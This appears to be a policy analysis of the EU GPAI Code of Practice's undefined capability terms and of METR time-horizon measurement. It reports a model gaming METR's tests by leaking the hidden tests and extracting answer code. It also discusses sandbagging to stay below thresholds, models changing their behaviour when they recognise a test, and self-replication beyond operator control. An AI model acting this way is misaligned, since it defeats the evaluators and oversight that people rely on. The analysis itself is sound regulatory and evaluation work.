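The company must report its tests to the AI Office, even if it leaves its definitions implicit while it works. Commitment 7 requires a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report. The Model Report must contain all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with the tasks, the scoring method and, where applicable, a comparison with human performance. For each relevant evaluation, the company must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs.

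An official at the AI Office could use this material to work out how the company defines long-horizon planning in practice, even if the report never states a definition. If each task labelled "day-long" were actually forty unrelated ten-minute repairs in a row, the official might well notice this from the samples but could not tell from a headline score.

The company must also describe the conditions under which its safety justification would no longer hold, and revise the report if it has reason to think the justification has been undermined. New tools or extra computing power can provide such a reason. If the company wants to let its agent run for a week or give it a payment card, and the change undermines the justification, it must finish a new assessment before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months in any case,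 with a few exceptions.

Under Measure 10.1, the company keeps a record of its key decisions. If it relies on a particular method to show that it followed the Code, it also records why it chose that method. The AI Office can ask for these records, so a company that picked the easiest of several published planning tests should expect to explain why.

### Rules that limit the choice of definition

Several of these steps require work that is "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the method that providers accept as the best at the time. A signatory therefore can't defend a weak test of self-replication by pointing out that its competitors use the same one.

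Establishing what would be good enough is harder. In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) observe that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which measures qualify or how to settle competing claims. They argue that the wider community of experts should set the standard through scientific debate, rather than leaving it to provider practice alone. They propose asking whether a method is technically feasible, whether its benefits justify its burden, and whether outsiders can check it. These criteria are sensible, and Eder and colleagues ground them in EU legal precedent, but the AI Office is not bound by them.

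Appendix 3 is more concrete about what evaluations require. They need internal validity, meaning the result is accurate within the test, and external validity, meaning it is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere. They must also be reproducible. External validity is the hardest requirement to meet for the coding agent, because a score on tidy programming exercises may be accurate and still be a poor guide to eight hours of work in a customer's disorderly code. The company can address this by documenting how its test environment differs from real use, but if the differences are large, the documentation will show the weakness without fixing it.

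The appendix also sets rules for elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. The company must at least match the tools and supporting software it expects customers to use with the model, and the skill of any malicious users in its scenarios. Testing the agent without internet access would break this rule if every customer will have that access. The requirement to match malicious users is less helpful for loss of control, because a scenario in which the model itself causes the harm may not include any.

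Evaluation teams must also have suitable expertise and access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safety measures. The appendix gives 20 business days as adequate time for most evaluations. That is workable for a day-long task but tight for a week-long one, because the team also has to build the test, fix its faults and analyse the results. Even if the team runs many attempts in parallel, it can't make any single attempt much shorter.

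Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators, who must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through management. If the signatory searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators, it may proceed without them, but it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few people have tested models for self-replication, so this exception may matter more for the four terms than for a capability such as hacking.

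The remaining exemption, in Appendix 2, is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with regard to a particular risk. The earlier model must have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication, and the signatory must know it well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies if the following conditions hold:

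- The signatory foresees no materially different scenario for the risk.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The signatory knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies for a particular risk, its provider doesn't need external evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the provider doesn't have to make the six-monthly updates either.

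The result can depend on how the company defines planning. Suppose its previous agent could handle only one-hour tasks. If the company measures planning with short programming puzzles that both agents solve almost perfectly, the scores will be equal and the new agent will look similarly safe. A benchmark of day-long tasks would show a large gap. The condition about other known differences should close this loophole, because the company can hardly claim not to know about an ability it advertises. The condition is a less reliable safeguard for self-reasoning, because companies do not advertise that ability.

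### The Code's legal force

The binding duties are in Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires providers of these models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. The Code uses the four terms to help specify what such duties involve. A signatory that neglects one of these terms hasn't automatically broken the law, but it has weakened its best evidence of compliance.

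Commentators disagree about how strong that evidence is. Gardhouse and colleagues agree with CSET that it amounts to a presumption of conformity, while a 2025 briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, describes the Code as offering no such presumption.

The law firm is right. Under Article 55(2) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, providers may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. The next sentence of Article 55(2) gives "the presumption of conformity" to providers that comply with such a standard, but only as far as the standard covers the obligation. The lawmakers used different words for codes and standards in neighbouring sentences, so it would be odd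 to read those words as meaning the same thing.

If the coding company had a presumption of conformity, it could show that it had met the standard, and the Commission would have to explain why that wasn't enough. Under the Code, a company that chose its own definition has to show that its tests and tiers were adequate for its own model, and the Commission can assess the case afresh.

The Commission endorsed the Code as a whole in an opinion of 1 August 2025, confirming that it meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55 (CADE, *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, 2025). This helps signatories, since the Commission can't easily argue later that the procedure itself was inadequate. But the opinion covered the text of the Code and did not approve any company's interpretation of self-replication or of a day-long task.

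The Act's original wording, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allowed the Commission to strengthen a code by approving it through an implementing act and giving it "general validity within the Union". The amendments of July 2026 removed that sentence, as the current text of Article 56 of the EU AI Act shows. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can still issue common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

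A harmonised standard could therefore change the status of the four terms more than a new edition of the Code would. It could set a test for self-replication or a scale for autonomy, and a provider that met it would gain a presumption of conformity, which the Code can't give. Under Article 56, the AI Office is also to encourage revisions of the Code as standards emerge, so signatories could also receive definitions through a revised Code. But when the Commission endorsed the Code in August 2025, it had not yet asked anyone to write such a standard.

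## Three views on whether the terms are precise enough

The Code's drafters and critics have mostly argued about the Code as a whole or its rules on safeguards, not about long-horizon planning or self-replication. Their arguments don't always apply to the four terms.

Some people think open wording suits a field that changes this quickly. Others think the wording is too open, though companies and campaigners object for opposite reasons. A middle position would keep the terms and attach measured thresholds to them.

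### The case for open wording

The nine experts who drafted the safety chapter call it "the best framework of its kind in the world" in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, but they also describe it as only one part of a larger regime. They ask for regular reviews, which could be less thorough than the original nine months of drafting, and say the Commission should be able to make emergency updates that take effect immediately in "very rare and exceptional cases".

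The statement doesn't mention any of the four capabilities or argue that a term is better left undefined. But the Code's drafters expect to revise it every two years, so exact definitions matter less in it than in a statute that may be in force for twenty years.

The form of the list also favours open wording. Providers use Appendix 1.3.1 to decide where to look, and they can look for something without an exact definition of it. A surveyor with "damp" on a checklist will inspect the cellar walls without first asking what moisture reading separates damp from dry. The reading becomes important when a bank has to decide whether to lend on the house. Similarly, precision becomes important under the Code when a provider sets its risk tiers, which must be measurable.

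A definition that is too narrow can also do harm. Under recital (g) of the Code, which invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the data "does not yet permit a complete assessment", providers should take current trends into account when they identify risks. A provider that follows this has to consider self-replication while its model can still do only parts of it. If the Code defined self-replication as completing a fixed list of steps, a model that could do all but one would fall outside the definition, and its provider would have an excuse to stop considering the risk.

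Numerical thresholds also go out of date. The AI Act's threshold for training computation covered only a handful of models when the Act passed. The European think tank interface later estimated that it covered about 33. Within a year of the Act's entry into force, the drafters were suggesting that the Commission update the threshold. Computation is much easier to measure than planning ability, so a numerical threshold for planning would probably have held up less well.

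The AI Office has started to fill some gaps by explaining how it reads the Code. A German trade-press article, *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), describes a July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce where the Office said that analysis of how people use a model can form part of monitoring after release. The Office also said that providers may rely on "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a model is judged by the danger it adds to what is already available, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Neither point concerns the four terms, but the Office could explain "long-horizon" in the same way without amending the Code.

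The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* offers a more systematic method. DG CNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy, published it in October 2026. It covers only Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, so it doesn't deal with the four terms, but its method would carry over to them. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words (literal interpretation), then the surrounding text and related law (systematic), then the purpose of the rule (teleological). It also applies two general principles of EU law: proportionality, and *effet utile*, which favours the reading that lets a rule achieve its aim. It ends with practical priorities and a detailed checklist for the measure most in need of clarification.

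This method clarifies "self-replication" surprisingly well. The ordinary meaning is making a copy of oneself, which would include duplicating a weights file on the same disk. The surrounding text narrows this, because the Code lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, and a duplicate file doesn't stop anyone from shutting the model down. The purpose of the chapter narrows it further, to running copies that an operator would have trouble finding or switching off.

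*Effet utile* then limits how narrowly the term can be read. If it covered only models that could also earn their own money, a provider wouldn't have to assess the capability until it was nearly complete, which is late for a rule intended to prevent harm. The resulting definition is something like a model's ability to start working copies of itself that its operator can't readily control. Another lawyer might reach a different definition by the same steps, but this one would at least help an evaluator choose a test.

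The method is less helpful for long-horizon planning. The term's meaning, context and purpose all suggest that the horizon should be long enough for serious harm to develop before anyone intervenes. That might be an afternoon for an attack on a power grid and a year for a fraud. No method of interpretation can establish an exact number of hours or how often the model has to succeed.

The main weakness of the case for open wording is that it relies on work others have yet to do. The Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine these providers on 2 August 2026, almost three months before DG CNECT published its report on Commitment 8. That report covers only one of the chapter's ten Commitments and leaves out those on identifying, analysing and accepting risk, where the four terms matter most.

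The drafters anticipated this problem. They warned that in the AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", and they wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. The unit had 38 in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, but for the Office as a whole. Gardhouse and colleagues note that METR alone employs about 30 people, who work almost entirely on the risks of autonomous models. Open wording is reasonable if a well-staffed regulator keeps explaining it, but it is riskier with the present staff.

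### The case that the wording is too open

Companies complain mainly that they can't tell what the Code will require of them. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He didn't single out any capability.

The law firm Paul, Weiss made a narrower version of the complaint in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The firm wrote that the final text contains much less detail than the drafts on what a company's risk framework should include, which leaves "a lack of clarity". It suggested that the Commission may be hoping that companies will agree on common requirements among themselves.

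Suppose a careful company tests its model on day-long software tasks, reports the results honestly and treats them as its assessment of long-horizon planning. A year later, the AI Office decides that planning is long-horizon only if it spans weeks, and that the company therefore never assessed the capability. The company now faces an investigation and perhaps a fine, which Soares puts at up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The principle of legal certainty, which requires that people be able to foresee how a rule will apply to them, is meant to prevent such outcomes, though EU courts tolerate some vagueness.

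Some critics worry more about the breadth of the rules. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Torchio and Goodger (2025) warn that an overly broad definition of systemic risk could burden developers and hold back even low-risk models. They warn just as firmly against lax rules. Their concern about breadth applies only partly to the four terms, because they discuss systemic risk rather than any single capability. A loosely worded entry also gives a company more to consider without necessarily requiring more tests.

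Companies also bear some responsibility for the missing detail. Torchio and Goodger report that industry strongly opposed strict measures on risk during drafting, and that the process led to significant concessions, especially in its last few months. They don't connect these concessions to the list of capabilities. Still, a numerical definition of self-replication would have been a strict measure, and companies can't easily complain that duties are vague if they also oppose making them exact.

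In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI regulation worldwide. They reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found detailed requirements for the structure of risk assessments but too little guidance on carrying them out. This finding fits the four entries fairly well, but it is weak evidence about the Code in particular. They interpret the Code's "trigger points" for extra testing as computing power thresholds, but the Code also lists time, development stages and user access as ways to set them.

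Scholars and campaigners worry that loose wording will let companies do too little. Gardhouse and colleagues, who make the most detailed argument, say the AI Act relies unusually heavily on industry to turn general requirements into concrete ones. Companies help write the standards and the Code, and then decide for themselves what these require. In most cases they also check their own compliance, since no regulator has to approve an AI system before release. The Code lets providers choose measures they consider "appropriate" or "state of the art", as long as they justify the choice. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that this flexibility helps the rules adapt, but argue that it "invites divergent interpretations and complicates enforcement".

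They illustrate the difficulty with a study of another part of the Act. In 2023, experts working with the appliedAI Initiative tried to sort 106 uses of AI into the Act's risk categories, and couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of them. The experts had only a draft of the Act, and deciding whether a recruitment tool is high-risk is a different task from deciding whether a model can plan. But even the draft categories were described at much greater length than "capabilities to operate autonomously" is.

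A provider could take advantage of this when testing for self-replication. It might define self-replication as a model stealing its own weights, test only for that in a well-guarded data centre, and truthfully report that the model failed to do so. A competitor might test whether its model can start copies of itself through a customer's cloud account, and report that it can. The competitor would look more dangerous only because it ran the more revealing test.

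Gardhouse and colleagues don't make this argument themselves. They mostly criticise the discretion providers have under the rules on safeguards, and they count the list of risk sources in the Code's favour because its entries "map closely" onto the problems that AI agents raise. On loss of control, they object that the Code offers little guidance on what to do about it and doesn't cover, for instance, emergency stops or procedures for overseeing agents. On this account, the list names roughly the right risk sources, and defining long-horizon planning wouldn't fix the problems that arise when a provider decides how to respond to them.

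Campaigners have also focused on other issues. Torchio and Goodger report that civil society organisations think the Code gives providers too much freedom to decide how they comply. They also cite a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, which found that industry had privileged access to Commission meetings during the drafting. For the next review, Torchio and Goodger ask for more kinds of fundamental-rights risk to be added to Appendix 1, but not for definitions of the capabilities already in it.

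SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, has focused on enforcement. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the Commission should use its powers "actively and early", starting with the few providers that develop the most capable models. She added that it shouldn't ignore loss of control just because there has been no visible "warning shot". Her advice seems to assume that the Commission can act on loss of control with the existing text, and is not a criticism of the wording.

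Companies and campaigners can both be right in their complaints, because an undefined term gives a provider freedom when it designs its tests but exposes the provider to risk when the AI Office reads the results. The risk will probably matter more to a cautious company than to a careless one, which will take advantage of the freedom.

### The case for adding thresholds

A compromise would keep the four terms as headings and attach a threshold to each. For each term, the AI Office would name a test and the result above which it would treat a model as having that capability. Companies would then know the thresholds and could not set their own.

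Support for this idea is mostly indirect. The Code's drafters asked the Commission to explore thresholds based on "capability-related considerations", but only for deciding which models belong in the Act's most regulated class. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that technical standards set no "concrete benchmarks or thresholds" for when an AI system is accurate enough to put on the market, but they are discussing high-risk systems. Kinniment and colleagues came closer in 2023 when they described autonomous replication and adaptation as a threshold that evaluators could test for, although they wrote before the Code existed and did not propose a legal rule.

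The best argument for shared thresholds comes from the Code itself. Measure 4.1 already requires every signatory to set measurable tiers for loss of control, and these would be easier to compare if every company used the same ones. Measure 1.1 also allows companies to draw on joint forecasts when they estimate how soon a model will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, which makes sense only if the companies define that tier the same way.

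A threshold could create a presumption that a provider can contest, as the Act's compute threshold does. For example, the AI Office could presume that a model is capable of long-horizon planning if it completes half of a set of week-long tasks, even if 50 per cent isn't a natural boundary. The provider could reply that the tasks were really collections of short ones.

The usual objection is that companies will train their models to get the test scores they want. Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but a high score for dangerous capabilities brings extra duties, so a developer would have a reason to stay just below the threshold. It could train the model to refuse or fail tasks that resemble the official ones, or stop improving the software around the model once the score got too close to the threshold. The model would be no safer when a customer asked for the same thing in different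 words.

This pressure would differ between the four terms. Companies sell autonomy and planning, so a provider that advertised an agent for week-long projects would contradict its own advertising if it reported that the agent had failed a week-long test. Few customers will pay for a model that can copy itself or tell when it is being tested, so providers have little commercial reason to avoid a convenient low score on self-replication or self-reasoning.

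Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing the threshold but keeping the tasks secret and replacing them regularly. The Code's rules on elicitation would also help. But secrecy would remove some of the certainty that made thresholds attractive to companies, because providers wouldn't know which tasks their models had to perform.

It is harder to say who should choose the numbers. A harmonised standard is the obvious route, since it would also give companies a presumption of conformity. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, most members of the European committee that writes AI standards come from industry, while academics and civil society groups often lack the resources to take part. A harmonised standard may therefore not satisfy people who object to companies writing their own tests. The process is also slow. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the standards for high-risk systems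 were due only in the fourth quarter of 2026, more than two years after the Act came into force, and that this delay was a key reason for postponing the rules for those systems.

Autonomy poses a further difficulty because it depends partly on the setting. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that a model's developer can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone builds the model into a particular agent, with its own tools and surroundings. A single autonomy score would come from one such arrangement, and it might rise if a customer added a better memory system or a longer time limit, even if the model stayed the same. A threshold could specify the arrangement, but it would go out of date whenever developers adopted a better one.

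### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether evaluators can measure each capability. Task length gives autonomy and planning something like a natural scale, and self-replication breaks down into steps that a model either completes or doesn't. Self-reasoning looks hardest to measure, because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. A sceptic could also object to using a mental word like "reasoning" for a model at all. The Code doesn't require the same treatment for all four capabilities, so if evaluators can measure only some of them, thresholds might be right for those and open wording for the rest.

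It also matters whether providers come to agree on what the terms mean. Recital (e) encourages them to share evaluation methods. If they settled on similar tests, leaving the terms undefined would do little harm, because companies could foresee what the AI Office expected and a provider with a conveniently narrow definition would stand out. Agreeing on an easy test wouldn't be enough, since the Code requires work beyond best practice. If providers' definitions continued to differ widely, it would be hard to keep arguing that guidance and cooperation were making up for the undefined terms.

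The AI Office may not need a definition to enforce the Code after an incident. Soares describes how an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and no official needed a threshold to see that the agent was operating autonomously. But most of the assessment happens before release, when the Office has only a company's test results and explanation of them.

Even then, the Office could often do without a definition. It could argue that a company described a danger in its own risk scenario and never tested for it, which would be poor work however "self-replication" is defined. It would need a definition if the company had tested thoroughly but disagreed with the Office about whether the results showed the capability. Defenders of open wording have to hope that most disputes will be about poor testing, while their critics expect some to depend on what the terms mean.

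## Autonomy and long-horizon planning: can they be measured?

Evaluators can measure how long a software task a model can finish on its own, at least up to about a working day. This is a usable test of "capabilities to operate autonomously" for one kind of work. Long-horizon planning is harder to test, because the same measurement rises when a model makes fewer careless mistakes, whether or not it plans any better. Another problem is that "autonomy" means different things in the AI Act, the Code and technical standards.

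### Three meanings of autonomy

Autonomy can mean independence from human intervention, light supervision, or the ability to finish a task unaided. The AI Act uses the first sense. Its definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12 explains this as some degree of independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention.

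The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system set a low bar for autonomy. They exclude systems that people operate entirely by hand, but a program can qualify even if a person types in all its inputs, as long as it produces the output by itself. A spam filter has this kind of autonomy, although it couldn't finish any job that takes a person an hour.

Autonomy means light supervision in Appendix 1.3.3(4), the Code's entry on human oversight. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds of up to €50 gives it more autonomy than a shop that approves every refund, even if both use the same model. The agent's permissions and logs show this difference, so no capability test is needed.

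Appendix 1.3.1(5), "capabilities to operate autonomously", is best read as the ability to finish tasks unaided. The wording alone doesn't settle this, since Recital 12 of the AI Act also describes a capability to operate without human intervention. But if point (5) meant the same as the recital, every AI system on the market would have the capability, and a provider would learn nothing about systemic risk by looking for it. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities at the frontier, so point (5) has to mean something the best models do better than simpler AI systems. The "level of autonomy" in Annex XIII is probably the same ability, since the annex lists it among a model's capabilities.

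ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), an international standard that defines AI terminology, uses a much stricter definition. It calls a system autonomous only if the system can change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that does its whole job without human help but cannot change its goals or domain is fully automated but not autonomous.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the role that an agent leaves to its user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work. At successively higher levels, the user is a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, and an approver who signs off on particular steps. At the highest level, the user is an observer who can watch the agent and stop it in an emergency. Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy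 as a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability.

The software agent from the earlier example, which works for eight hours while nobody looks, comes out differently under each definition:

| Definition | What makes something autonomous | The eight-hour software agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(1) | Some independence from human involvement | Autonomous, like a spam filter |
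| ISO/IEC 22989 | Changing its own goals or domain of use without outside control | Not autonomous while it keeps to its task |
| Feng and colleagues; the Code, Appendix 1.3.3(4) | How little the user supervises it | Highly autonomous until the evening |
| The Code, Appendix 1.3.1(5) | Ability to finish tasks unaided | Depends on how often it does the job correctly |

These differences could matter in a dispute. Recital (d) of the safety chapter leaves room for signatories to use international standards where they cover the same matters. A provider might cite ISO/IEC 22989 and report that none of its models is capable of autonomy. The AI Office would have good grounds to reject this, because the standard defines vocabulary and doesn't cover the assessment of systemic risk, and its definition of autonomy would exclude most of the unsupervised work that makes agents risky.

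### Whether autonomy belongs to the model or the system

The level of oversight is clearly a property of the system, because customers decide how much freedom to give an agent. The model's provider can only try to predict that freedom or restrict it in the terms of use.

The ability to finish tasks unaided is more complicated to measure, because a model can act only through a program that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. Evaluators call this program a scaffold. METR chooses a scaffold for each model it tests and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, so its scores measure the model and scaffold together.

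Samwald and colleagues partly resolve this in Recital (b). The chapter is relevant only to providers of models, not to AI systems, but their assessments should include the surrounding software and the computing resources available while the model runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. The glossary adds that a single "model" may exist in many versions, some with access to different tools. When a provider assesses a systemic risk, "model" generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk.

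Under these rules, it makes sense to attribute the capability to the model, just as an engine has a power rating that can only be measured by connecting the engine to something. If a provider tests its model with a bare scaffold and reports weak autonomy, that result depends on the scaffold as much as on the model.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known measure of what a model can do unaided is the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to express a model's ability in human working time. If a model has a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours, METR would expect it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

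METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to make timed attempts at each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, typically with about four human attempts at each. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

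The model then attempts each task in six independent runs, with limits on time and on the amount of text it may process, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores each run as a success or a failure, and people check any that look suspicious. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, so it could fit into the 20 business days that the Code treats as adequate for most evaluations.

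Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. The curve relates the probability of success, *p*, to the human time for the task, *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. (A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1.) The number α reflects the model's general ability, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. To find the horizon at a chosen success rate *q*, METR puts *q* in place of *p* and solves for *t*:

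*t* = 2^[(α − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))) / β]

At 50 per cent the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is simply 2^(α/β).

A model will usually fail some tasks well below its time horizon and complete some above it, so the horizon is not the length of the longest task it can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as based on that. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can run. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person five hours in one hour, while another might run all night without achieving anything.

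### How long is "long"?

The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on its original task suite at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes for 80 per cent.

Those two numbers are enough to work out the curve, though the calculation below is not a METR result. The longer horizon, 289 minutes, is 10.7 times the shorter one, 27 minutes, or about 3.42 doublings. Between the two horizons, the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, which lowers the log odds by ln 4, or 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 3.42 gives a slope β of about 0.405, so each doubling in task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

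A 90 per cent success rate means odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.197, and dividing it by 0.405 gives 5.42 doublings. Halving 289 minutes 5.42 times leaves a little under 7 minutes.

| Success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 7 minutes | Arithmetic from the two estimates |

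Two providers could therefore use the same test results to describe this model differently, one as capable of half a day's work and the other as reliable only for jobs that take minutes.

The success rate a provider should use depends on the danger it has in mind. A high success rate is relevant if a model has to get past a security team that will shut it down after one mistake, but 10 per cent may be enough if it can try a hundred times without anyone noticing. For Opus 4.5, the same curve gives a 10 per cent horizon of about 206 hours, or five working weeks, though this is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The Code already requires signatories to write risk scenarios, which they could use to choose a success rate before testing starts.

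The 90 per cent figure is also unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. A tiny change in the estimated success rate can therefore shift the horizon by many minutes within that range, which includes both 7 and 27 minutes. This also means that extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

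Nguyen and Fithian also tested a version of the curve, first tried in a METR research note, in which every model has the same slope. It predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than METR's usual version did on eleven of twelve measures. With a common slope, the ratio between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons is the same for every model. The large gap for Opus 4.5, and The Decoder's conclusion that the model mainly excels at longer tasks, may therefore partly reflect noise.

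### How far the numbers can be trusted

A systemic risk tier under the Code needs a level, such as "completes day-long tasks", and time horizons measure levels less reliably than trends. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

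For Opus 4.5, that factor would put the time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours, so the model could fall on either side of a tier set at an eight-hour day. The analysis is one person's work and AI wrote nearly all its code, but its main point is easy to accept. If METR's contractors were all slower than the average professional, every horizon would be too long but the trend would look the same. The trend is therefore useful to Signatories when they estimate, as the Code requires, how soon they will exceed the next tier.

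When METR (2026) moved to its larger task suite in January, it recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. This is mildly reassuring about the levels of the estimates, but the old margins were wide. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from limited data.

The bigger problem is that the tasks are no longer hard enough for the models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. Five weeks later, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

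In June, METR (2026) ran into a different difficulty when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

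| How METR treats the cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Assuming a 40-hour work week, these estimates are somewhat more than a day, almost two weeks, and nearly seven weeks. If a provider had set a tier at week-long tasks, the model would be below it or well above it, depending on how the evaluators scored the cheating.

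METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A regulator who wanted a single number for this model would have had to rely on METR's judgement instead.

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for judging whether a customer would get honest work from the model, but it works less well for assessing loss of control. An agent that breaks the rules of its environment to reach a goal seems more worrying than one that gives up, yet the standard method lowers its score for doing so. Counting every cheat as a success is no better, since copying an answer from a hidden file doesn't show that a model could do a week's work. A provider would do better to report the time horizon and the cheating separately, as METR did here,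 and treat the cheating as evidence about the model's propensities and its ability to evade oversight.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came out on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in the second half of the title that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

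*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that task length is doubling every 3.6 months. These are press accounts of other press accounts, so they deserve less weight than METR's own figures. If they are right, the best models can already reach a tier for week-long tasks.

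### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Most jobs aren't like that. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of testing it automatically. METR also compares its human timings to those of a new employee or freelancer, and someone who already knows the project would often be faster.

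OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's own agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied widely by kind of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

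In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses this sort of data to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that agents achieve an 80 per cent success rate on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An extrapolation of METR's chart to current models gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

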